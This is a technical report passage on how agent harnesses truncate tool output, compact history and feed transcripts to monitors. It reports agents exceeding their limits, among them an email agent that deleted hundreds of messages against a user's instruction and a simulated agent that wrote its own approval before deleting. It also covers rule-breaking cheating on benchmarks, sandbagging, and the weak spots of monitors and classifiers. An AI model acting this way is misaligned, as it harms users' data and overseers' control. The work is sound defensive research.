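Here $T$ is the number of turns in the run and $j$ is the turn that produced the output. The cheaper model costs $p_{\text{in}}$ per token it reads and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token it writes, and the main model costs $p_{\text{cache}}$ per cached token it rereads. The digest is $\sigma$ times as long as the original output, and the summarising instructions are $e$ times as long. If the digest and the instructions are very short, the right-hand side is close to $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{cache}}$. With prices of \$0.15 and \$0.30 per million tokens, this ratio is 0.5, so one remaining turn is enough.

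Yet plain truncation cost the same as digests or slightly less at all five size thresholds Kumar tested for each combination of harness and model. When the threshold was so high that only the largest outputs got a digest, costs rose in two of the four combinations, because these outputs were rare and often came too late in the run.

A digest is therefore worth using only if it preserves information better. Kumar did not measure whether it does, and cites only one comparison. In tests of AgentDiet, a system that shortens the record of an agent's run, the agent solved 60% of tasks with the best digest method and 58% with tool outputs deleted altogether.

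### Saving the full output to a file

The harness can instead save the whole output to a file and give the agent a short preview with a reference to that file, which the agent can search or read selected lines from. Vectara's *Tool-output offloading*, the documentation of a commercial agent platform, describes a reference that contains the file's identifier, its size and line count, a description of its structure, and the tools that can read it. In its example, the description shows a list of 500 rows with six fields each. Without this information, an agent that sees only a few rows in the preview could not tell how many there are.

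However, the agent may never open the file, or may search it for the wrong word. A search for "error" will miss a log line that contains only "FAILED". Each read also takes another turn, and Vectara notes that long free text is harder to navigate than structured data. A harness can require the agent to read the file before it answers. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* cites Roh and Han (2026), who found that agents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved, and that rejecting such answers raised accuracy.

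The agent can use the file only if it has a tool that can read it, so Vectara leaves the feature off for agents without one. The file also needs real line breaks so that the agent can read it one page at a time. By default, Pydantic's toolkit saves structured data as one long line, so a request for the first page returns everything and the second page is empty. A setting that writes one record per line fixes this.

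### Current defaults

The Claude Code limits below come from Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, and the Codex value comes from OpenAI's sample configuration from the same month. Kumar reported SWE-agent's limit in October 2026. Conversions assume four characters per token.

| Harness and tool | Limit | What the agent gets above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, successful shell command | About 30,000 characters (7,500 tokens) | A short preview of the start and the path of a saved file |
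| Claude Code, failed shell command | About 10,000 characters (2,500 tokens) | The start and end, with no file path |
| Claude Code, external MCP tool | 25,000 tokens | A reference to a saved file |
| Codex | 12,000 tokens in the sample; otherwise set by the model | Shortened text |
| SWE-agent | 100,000 characters (25,000 tokens) | Shortened text |
| Pydantic's toolkit | 10,000 characters (2,500 tokens) | A preview and a reference to a saved file |

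Claude Code gives the agent the least text when a command fails, although that is when the log matters most. It treats most commands that end with exit code 1 as failures, including some that only report a difference between two files. When a failing log is long, Claude Code reads back a portion of the output, 30,000 characters by default, and gives the agent the start and end of that portion. An operator can check whether the agent receives the log's true last line by running a failing command that prints a long log with a known ending. The agent can keep the middle available by writing the log to a file as part of the command.

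Two similar settings control Claude Code's shell output. Raising BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH lets the harness read back more output, but the agent receives no more than before. For successful commands, the newer bashOutputMaxChars increases both the amount the harness reads back and the amount the agent receives, up to 128,000 characters. An operator who changes only the older setting might wrongly conclude that output size has no effect on the agent.

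For external tools, the operator's limit may not apply. Anthropic lets the developer of an MCP server declare a limit for each tool, up to 500,000 characters (about 125,000 tokens). For text, the declared limit overrides the operator's MAX_MCP_OUTPUT_TOKENS setting, so lowering that setting to 5,000 would not restrict a tool with a higher declared limit. The operator has to check the limits declared for each server's tools or shorten the server's replies before they reach Claude Code.

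OpenAI's sample Codex configuration has a single output limit setting for all tools. Since version 0.152.0, released on September 1, 2026, an operator can also set a limit for each external tool, which overrides the general one. *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable*, a third-party guide, suggests a general limit of about 15,000 tokens and higher limits for selected tools, such as 60,000 to 100,000 for code search, but includes no tests of these numbers. Starting with a low limit is still sensible for tools the operator hasn't measured, provided the agent can recover what the cap removes.

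Defaults can change without the operator noticing. In November 2025, Codex cut any output over 256 lines or 10 KB to its first and last 128 lines, according to a post reproduced in timkellogg.me's *codex truncated tool calls* (2025). A test of Codex from that month is weak evidence about the current version, so test results should include the harness version as well as the limit.

These limits apply to each result separately, and agents can request several at once. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a prompt that tells the model to decide which files it needs and read them in one parallel batch. Ten reads of 12,000 tokens each would add 120,000 tokens before the model's next decision. To limit how much arrives between two decisions, an operator needs a separate limit on the batch.

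### Why the harness must announce a cut

Without a notice that results were cut, an agent cannot distinguish a shortened list from a complete one. In one condition of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, the agent received only the first match. With an extra line in the prompt instructing it to be careful, every agent acted about as often whether or not a second record matched (a difference of at most 9 percentage points). The line made 23 of the 36 agents much less willing to act even when only one record matched. So an instruction to be careful can make an agent hesitate, but it can't replace the missing information.

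A general warning in the tool's description may not be enough either. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes search tools whose documentation states that they return at most five results. When a search returned exactly five calendar events, the model assumed there were no others and answered from the partial list. A notice in the result, such as "5 of 23 events shown", would give the model the total when it reads the list.

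Kumar's runs offer some evidence that the wording of a notice affects what agents do next. The harnesses cut 518 outputs, under 1% of the total, but the cuts occurred in 367 of the 600 runs. The notice included advice in 468 cases, such as using a search command to narrow the request, and only marked the cut in the other 50. Agents narrowed their next query after 76.9% of the cuts with advice and after 44.0% of those without. Only one cut with advice came just before the end of a run, and no agent repeated the identical command.

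The comparison is observational, so the advice may not explain the whole difference. The two kinds of notice may have come from different tools or followed different kinds of request. Kumar also didn't check whether the narrower query found the missing content, so the 76.9% figure measures only how often the agent tried one. The agent didn't narrow its query after almost a quarter of the cuts that came with advice.

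These results are compatible with the absence of second-page requests in *Agents Don't Paginate*, because narrowing a search is different from asking for the next part of the same result. They suggest that a notice should recommend a specific query and not just mention that more text exists. A useful notice contains the original size, the part that remains, the location of the full output and a suggested next step:

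`[60,000-token log. Showing the first 5,000 and last 5,000 tokens. Full log: test-17.txt. Search it for "FAILED" before reporting the result.]`

Some harnesses already provide parts of this. In *Move shell to use truncate_text (#6842)*, a change to Codex's code, the shortened text includes the number of missing tokens. In an online course from Vercel, a web-hosting company, shortened search results include the total number of matches. *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, has the strictest rule. None of its tools may shorten a result silently, and every reply includes the page number, the total number of pages, whether more content exists and how many tokens the agent has left.

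Totals have to cover the full output. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's text search could shorten a list of match counts and then add up only the counts that remained, so the total looked complete but was too low. The harness should also put its notices in a fixed place outside the tool's text, since a web page can contain a false line such as "end of results".

The harness can also restrict what an agent does after a partial read. Claude Code normally requires the agent to read a file before editing it, and a read does not count if it ended with a notice that the view was partial. Anthropic has relaxed the rule for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, which can edit some files without reading them. An operator could apply a similar rule to riskier actions, for example by blocking a deletion if the agent chose its target from a shortened list.

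### A worked choice

Suppose a company's coding agent makes 10,000 tool calls over 100 runs, and the harness has recorded these raw sizes:

| Size of output in tokens | Calls | Average size | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 9,000 | 250 | 2,250,000 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 120 | 7,000 | 840,000 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 60 | 15,000 | 900,000 |
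| Over 25,000 | 20 | 60,000 | 1,200,000 |

The 90th percentile is about 1,000 tokens, and the 99th is between 5,000 and 10,000. A cap of $L$ tokens affects every output larger than $L$. If $r_i$ is the size of output $i$, the cap removes

$$S(L) = \sum_i \max(0,\; r_i - L)$$

tokens in total. The last column below divides the extra tokens that each cap removes by the extra calls it affects, compared with the row above it.

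| Cap | Calls affected | Tokens removed | Share of all tool output | Extra tokens removed per extra call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 20 | 700,000 | 10% | 35,000 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 1,300,000 | 19% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 1,940,000 | 29% | 5,300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,540,000 | 52% | 2,000 |

Lower caps remove more text, but they interfere with many more calls for a smaller gain from each. The operator can't choose a safe cap from the table alone and also needs the results of the earlier tests. Suppose the agent followed its standing rule with a listing of 10,000 tokens but broke it more often at 50,000. The operator could choose 10,000, the largest size that passed. A cap of 25,000 might also be safe, but nobody has tested it, and a cap of 5,000 would affect another 120 calls with no measured benefit.

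The chosen cap affects only 0.8% of calls, but if those calls are spread at random over the 100 runs, about 55 runs contain at least one truncated result. The agent will also use tokens to recover the missing output. If it follows 62 of the 80 truncated results with another query, and each query adds 2,300 tokens, the net reduction falls from 1,300,000 tokens to about 1,157,000.

Eighty outputs are few enough for someone to read the parts that the cap would remove. Suppose they come from four kinds of tool:

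| Tool | Calls affected | Evidence at risk | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and build logs | 36 | The final error, or the earlier one that caused it | Keep both ends and save the full log |
| File reads | 24 | A definition or warning further down | Return a range of lines and require a full read before an edit |
| Job and database lists | 12 | A better match, or the owner of a record | Filter by owner, show the total and cut only between records |
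| Web pages | 8 | The main text, below menus and notices | Extract the main text and save the page |

Shortening every tool's output the same way would be risky. A test log might have 60,000 tokens, with 400 passing tests and one failure on the last line. If the harness keeps only the first 10,000 tokens, the agent sees only passing tests and may report that the code works. A monitor that reads the same shortened log has no evidence that the report is false. Keeping 5,000 tokens from each end preserves the failure, and the agent can search the saved file for a cause in the middle.

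Keeping both ends of the job list would not be enough, because the user's own job could be on any line. A query for that user's jobs would probably return far fewer than 10,000 tokens, so the cap would not apply. If the agent still requests the whole list, the harness can return the first complete records with the total number of records, and refuse a deletion until the agent has run the narrower query.

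## Shortening the agent's history without losing its rules

An output cap limits the size of each tool result, but many small results can still fill the context window. The harness then has to shorten the history, and it may remove a standing rule along with the text around it.

### An email agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

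The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the same cause but attributes it to her. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Yue also said she might have missed one when she tried to remove every instruction that told the agent to be proactive. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, blames the move from a small list to a whole inbox. A small inbox is a poor test of this risk because the agent may finish it before compaction runs.

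Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in a simulation. The simulated inbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total, and the harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens. The agent ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and read the emails in pages of up to 25. A full page averaged about 8,500 tokens, so a cap of 10,000 tokens per page would have left most pages intact, but twelve full pages were enough to trigger compaction.

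The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to keep going but did not approve any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule (8%) and 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped it (37%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued in five ways.

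### From trigger to continuation

Compaction has four steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction at a set share of the context window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual share at 90% to 95%.
2. The harness sends the history to a model, usually the agent's own, and asks for a summary.
3. The harness removes the old messages from the agent's context and inserts the summary. Some harnesses also keep the most recent turns, or the system message, which holds the operator's general instructions.
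4. The agent continues from the summary and the next message. It cannot see what the summary left out.

The request in step 2 differs between harnesses. In Anthropic's documented prompt, the request covers anything that would help the agent continue, such as the current state and next steps. OpenClaw's prompt has a separate section for constraints and preferences. Wang and colleagues used OpenClaw's prompt in the inbox test, and the summaries still left out the rule three times out of four.

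Summaries stay short even when the history is long. In further tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens became summaries of about 350 to 860 tokens, at most 1.28 times as long as summaries of 10,000-token histories. The summariser therefore has to fit ten times as much text into about the same space, which leaves less room for any rule. In records of tool use, the best open-model summariser kept about 90% of the rules in 10,000-token histories but 36% of those in 100,000-token histories.

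### Clearing old tool outputs

A harness can also shorten the history without summarizing it, by replacing old tool outputs with a short placeholder and keeping every user message, every tool call and the agent's own reasoning. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) calls this observation masking and tests it in SWE-agent, where tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

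In the 100-turn example, which reached 110,000 tokens, clearing all but the last ten outputs leaves 10,000 + 100 × 300 + 10 × 700 = 47,000 tokens, plus the placeholders. After 1,000 turns the context would still reach 317,000 tokens. Because clearing only slows the growth, a very long run eventually needs a summary as well.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared three ways of handling the agent's history on 500 software tasks. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

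| Model | Full history | Old outputs cleared | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, \$1.12 | 15.0%, \$0.55 | 16.0%, \$0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, \$0.51 | 24.6%, \$0.46 | 24.8%, \$0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, \$1.29 | 54.8%, \$0.61 | 53.8%, \$0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, \$0.41 | 35.6%, \$0.18 | 36.0%, \$0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, \$0.56 | 36.4%, \$0.24 | 31.4%, \$0.25 |

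Clearing solved about as many tasks as summaries did and cost less in four of the five set-ups. Both methods roughly halved the cost of the full history in most set-ups. In the last row, unlike the others, both methods solved significantly fewer tasks than the full history did.

Summaries cost more than clearing partly because they need extra model calls, which made up as much as 7% of the total cost. They also tended to lengthen runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with clearing. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, a struggling agent also takes more actions after its history is summarized.

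Combining the methods worked best in a smaller test of 50 tasks. The harness cleared old outputs from the start and wrote a summary only after many more turns. This cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The number of outputs to keep depends on the harness. Keeping ten turns worked well for SWE-agent, but another harness, OpenHands, did much worse with that setting and needed 58 turns.

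These results do not show that summaries preserve rules. As Salle and colleagues point out, both methods in the comparison left the original task prompt in place, so neither could lose a rule stated there. Clearing can still remove a rule the agent read in a file, because it arrived as tool output. It can also remove evidence, such as who owns a job. The agent can repeat the tool call, but a database or web page may return something different the second time.

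### What a missing rule does to behaviour

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. In one scenario, a company rule forbids email to outside addresses. The agent does a series of harmless tasks, the harness compacts the history, and the user then asks the agent to email an outside lawyer. A program checks the recipient in the agent's tool call, so the result does not depend on another model's judgement.

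The main experiment ran each combination of seven models, nine tasks and seven conditions three times, for 1,323 episodes. When the full history contained the rule, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall and 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes. Measured against that baseline, compaction undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect.

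Whether agents broke the rule depended on whether it was still in the summary. Across five of the models, agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary had dropped it and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it. A further test on GLM-5.1 separated the effect of the missing rule from that of the history's length. The model never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, and in none when he restored it to the same summary.

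Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the violation rate for each pair over 15 episodes.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The choice of summariser affected how often agents broke the rule more than the choice of agent did. Averaged across agents, the violation rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged across summarisers, it ranged from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek as the agent. The agent still mattered, since Claude broke the rule far less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. An operator who changes either model therefore has to repeat the test.

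Models depend on the context more for some rules than for others. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a required region for deployments, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations by 6 points for dangerous requests that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A test that contains only obviously dangerous requests would miss most of the problem.

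Shorter summaries lost the rule more often. As Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few operators would ask for a 15-word summary, but Chen's histories were also short. Wang and colleagues' summaries were about as long as Chen's longest ones but had to cover 100,000 tokens. An attacker can also affect what a summary keeps by planting text in the history.

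Cutting the history down to only the most recent text led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for summaries in the same test. Keeping both the oldest and the newest turns led to none, because the rule was in the oldest turn. That method would not protect a rule the user adds halfway through a run.

### How many rules survive

For each of three kinds of history (chat, tool use and research), Wang and colleagues placed 15 different rules in 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, giving 750 test cases per kind. Most methods of shortening the history dropped most of the rules, and on average only 17% remained. That average covers 24 combinations of method and kind of history, with results from 0% to 98%. Two methods, one that keeps the last five turns and one that deletes individual words, write no summary and lost almost every rule. Without those two, the average is about 23%.

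Even in the best result, the share of rules kept depended heavily on the kind of history. With OpenClaw's prompt and histories of 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of rules in research and 88% in tool use, but only 7% in chat. Each shorter chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could easily mistake an early rule for part of a finished task, although the rules began "For the rest of this session". The 100,000-token research histories were single runs, yet the best open-model summariser still kept under 20% of their rules.

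The methods did little better on rules that real people had written. In 126 cases from software projects, no method kept the rule more than 28.6% of the time. Some rules survived because the agent had repeated them while it worked.

Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive summarisation. In the tool-use histories, marking a rule as important and valid for the whole session raised its survival rate from 9% to 24% with Anthropic's prompt, and from 24% to 37% with OpenClaw's. Placement had a larger effect. With OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of rules placed at the start of the history survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end, so a rule stated only once, before the work begins, is the most likely to be dropped.

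Salle and colleagues found that a larger share of constraints survived in 44 real coding sessions than in the Wang study. The next summary after each session's compaction kept 81% of 269 user constraints, or about 75% according to a second judge. But over a third of those constraints described features to build, which summaries rarely drop, while all the rules in the Wang study governed how to work or respond. The two averages therefore cover different mixes of constraints. The real sessions also used other models and another harness, and the 81% covers only one compaction.

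Losses can build up over a run. If each summary keeps a rule with probability $q$, independently of the others, and no later summary restores a lost rule, the chance that it survives $k$ compactions is

$$q^k$$

At $q$ = 95%, the rule survives two compactions 90% of the time and 15 compactions 46% of the time. In the benchmark runs by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.4 compacted about twice per run with a trigger of 380,000 tokens and about 15 times with a trigger of 160,000. A higher trigger therefore means fewer chances to lose the rule, but each summary covers more text, which lowers $q$. No published test shows which effect is larger over a whole run.

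In one of the benchmarks, the task prompt contained three rules against cheating. The first summary of a run omitted 0.92 of them on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Part of the rise over a run may come from these differences between models, because the GPT models compacted their history more often and so wrote more of the late summaries.

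### Why success scores hide the loss

The same study tested whether frequent compaction lowers benchmark scores. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch or train small language models. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scores barely changed between compaction at 160,000 tokens and compaction at 380,000. Results on the task of training small language models varied too much to support a conclusion for any agent model.

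After a compaction, the agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading the code it has written, running the tests again and consulting the documentation. Those steps don't recover the rules against copying the original program or using the internet, because the rules were only in the first message. The score counts how many tests the finished program passes, so it doesn't fall when the agent forgets the rule against copying, and copying could even raise it.

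The real coding sessions show the same pattern. Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to change. A request for a new button soon results in code that can remind the agent of it, but an instruction to leave the login page alone does not.

Salle and colleagues measured which rules the summaries contained but did not find that missing rules caused cheating, which began before the first compaction in their runs. They suggest that an agent already breaking a rule might be less likely to repeat it in a summary. The evidence that a dropped rule leads to violations comes from Chen's experiments and the simulated inbox.

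Scores do fall for some models. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction tasks with the lowest trigger and about 0.60 with triggers of 260,000 tokens or more. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's. A drop in score is a reason to change the compaction settings, though the lack of a drop isn't evidence that the rules survived.

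### Storing rules outside the summary

The simplest protection is to put a rule in a part of the context that the harness never compacts. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a preserved system message. It added 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool output. After the email incident, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved her rule to memory. Saving a rule there helps only if the harness reloads the memory after each compaction.

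Users often cannot edit the system message, and rules can arrive in the middle of a run. In both cases, the harness can pin each rule by storing it word for word outside the history and reinserting it after every compaction. Chen's version also checks that the new context still contains the rules. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history, and pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models.

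Pinning did not make the agents refuse legitimate work. On permitted versions of the same requests, such as an email to a colleague, they completed 99% of tasks with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

The harness first has to find the rules. Asking the summariser to preserve every session-wide rule helps but is not enough. In the chat histories, it raised rule survival from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. Wang and colleagues preserved far more rules with a separate extractor, a small language model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list. The harness appends this list after the summary.

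The table compares the extractor with the average of six compaction methods. To measure obedience, the researchers asked the agent's model to choose between a response that followed the rule and one that broke it. When the model wasn't given any rule, it chose the rule-following response about half the time.

| | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules kept by compaction alone | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
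| Rules kept by the extractor | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| Obedience with the full history | 65.1% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
| Obedience after compaction | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Obedience after compaction with the list | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

In this test, the model did little better after compaction alone than with no rule. Compaction with a list of rules at the end was safer than keeping the full history, where the rule was about 100,000 tokens back and may have had less effect.

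The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, such as a ban on sending email. It kept 88% of them overall and 83% in chat, but losing these rules often does the most harm. Showing users the list would let them add missing rules. The extractor takes rules only from user messages, so a web page cannot add a rule to the list. This also excludes company policies that the agent reads in a file, so the operator has to pin them directly.

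Rules also change. A user who says "delete nothing until I confirm" may later approve some deletions and not others. The published extractor adds new rules and skips duplicates, but it has no described step for retiring old ones. A harness could store the approval next to the rule:

`[User rule, turn 1: "Delete nothing until I confirm." Approved so far: newsletters only.]`

Chen describes two limits of pinning. The harness can pin only rules it can quote, so unstated expectations get no protection. An agent may also believe a recent forged operator message that cancels the pinned rules. Such messages raised the violation rate from 0% to 17%, and labelling the pinned rules as the operator's own lowered it only to 10%. Chen concludes that real changes to the rules need a channel outside the text the model reads.

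An agent can also break a rule it has just received. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the email agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. In one session, the agent itself wrote what looked like an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The tool had no separate approval step. A harness that required the user's approval before any deletion would have stopped all 13, whatever the summary contained.

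### When a short record works better than the full history

Keeping the full history also has drawbacks. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three models on 100-turn conversations. Each turn reported changes to a budget, warehouse stock, a laboratory protocol or a project plan, then asked a question with one exact answer. In one version the model saw the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, and in the other it saw only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state.

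With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Over the whole conversation, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the state summary. Harder questions alone don't explain the fall, because in conversations that stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

Suppose a warehouse receives 40 crates, sends out 15 and then corrects the first number to 38. With the full history, the model has to find and combine all three messages, and the history may still contain an earlier wrong answer of 25. The summary gives the current stock of 23. A second experiment, on 48 short mathematics problems, isolated the effect of the model's own replies. Removing them raised the success rate from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini and from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B. The gain for Llama-4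 Scout was smaller and not statistically significant. In the 100-turn test, the summary not only removed the replies but also shortened the text and did the arithmetic, so its benefit has several possible causes.

The gain is a best case for summaries, because a program computed the exact state and wrote them without errors. Şenol expects summaries written by a model to do less well. The three models in the long test, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, are also old or small by late 2026 standards. By contrast, Mittal found that a shortened history hurts multi-step work, but Mittal's version removed results that later steps needed, whereas Şenol's kept them.

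An operator can often get a reliable record of this kind without using a model. A computing cluster has a list of the user's jobs, a file system has the current files, and the harness can log which actions the user has approved. After compaction, the harness can query these sources and insert the results next to the pinned rules. The model-written summary then only has to cover what a program can't look up, such as why the agent chose one repair over another.

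The agent's own replies are a poor guide to whether it has lost track. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% with the full history, but its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike in wording and its reasoning stayed nearly as coherent. Comparing the agent's statements with the stored record, such as its count of remaining jobs with the cluster's, would expose errors that fluent, consistent answers hide.

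## Choosing which tool output the monitor reads, and in what form

A monitor can read different text from the agent. The operator can give the monitor the whole transcript, the agent's actions without the tool outputs, the transcript in fixed chunks, facts that another model has extracted, or a short view from which it can open the originals. A shorter input may be easier to judge, but it also hides some kinds of harm.

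Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Jake for dinner. The agent finds Jake's payment address in an email at turn 12, and at turn 60 it sends the money to an address that differs by one letter. What the monitor can notice depends on its input:

- The whole transcript contains both addresses, although the monitor may not connect them across 48 turns.
- Without tool outputs, the email is missing and the payment looks like what the user asked for.
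- In chunks, the monitor reads the email and the payment separately.
- A list of payments contains the wrong address but nothing to compare it with, unless the extractor also recorded the address in the email.
- A short view exposes the mismatch only if the monitor opens the email.

A monitor sees all the evidence at once only if it reads the whole transcript. Monitors detect less on long transcripts, though reminders and repeated checks recover part of the loss. Reading the whole transcript also exposes the monitor to any text an attacker has planted.

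### Actions without tool outputs

Claude Code's auto mode gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic tested other inputs on real agent actions that went further than the user wanted. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier less accurate. The test added both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from tool outputs. With tool calls alone, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that the user had clearly requested.

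The deployed version missed nine of the 52 actions in that set (17%), so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not approved overwriting the project's history. Giving the classifier more tool output would probably not have prevented those errors.

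Other errors do come from the missing text. Without it, the classifier can't tell whether an address is wrong, a job belongs to somebody else, or the agent misread a table. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that withheld tool results explained much of the error when monitors reviewed longer plans before execution.

An operator can restore some of this evidence without restoring the tool outputs. According to Anthropic, the classifier now receives a code repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted. Anthropic made changes of this kind, and added new rules on sharing data, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic never had access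 to, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Such facts take few tokens, and the harness can get them from the system instead of from text that a stranger wrote. For the payment to Jake, the harness could look up his address in the user's contacts and put it next to the tool call. But somebody has to decide in advance which facts the monitor needs for each kind of action.

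A short input may also keep accuracy stable over a long session. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject commands. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, whose classifier doesn't read tool outputs, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't change with session length. The study didn't include a classifier that reads tool outputs, so we can't tell from it whether leaving them out kept the rate steady.

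### Fixed chunks

Chunking keeps all the text but gives the monitor only one piece at a time. A small experiment tested chunking on MALT, a set of labelled agent transcripts from METR, which evaluates AI models. It used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens. Of these, 293 were harmless, and in the other 260 an agent was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could.

The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model with a context window of a million tokens. It scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 consecutive messages. For the chunked version, the highest chunk score became the transcript's score. The threshold for a flag was 50.

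| What the agent did | Share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the task | About 93% |
| Imitated a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | Small gain |
| Reasoned about things the task didn't call for (53 transcripts) | None |
| Gave up with resources left (17 transcripts) | None |

These percentages are shares of the transcripts that the monitor missed when it read them whole, not overall detection rates. For example, if the monitor had caught 10 of 50 transcripts when reading them whole, and chunking had caught 93% of the other 40, detection would have risen from 20% to about 94%. Chunking missed only one transcript that the monitor had caught when reading it whole.

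The gains were probably uneven because some behaviour shows signs in only a few turns, which a chunk can isolate, but the experiment didn't measure how concentrated the signs were. In the last two categories, both methods scored every transcript near zero, so the monitor failed to recognise the behaviour even in shorter inputs.

The experiment was a 30-hour project that tested one small monitor and one chunk size. Most of the sandbagging came from instructions to the agent, and the experimenter removed those instructions before the monitor read the transcript. A stronger monitor might miss less when reading the whole transcript and so gain less from chunking.

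Chunking also gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, as happens with injection filters that read an output in pieces. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, then for harmless transcripts with 25 chunks it flags $1 - 0.995^{25}$, or about 12%. Among 100,000 such transcripts, reviewers would get about 11,800 false alarms instead of 500. To keep the false alarm rate for whole transcripts at 0.5%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of harmless chunks.

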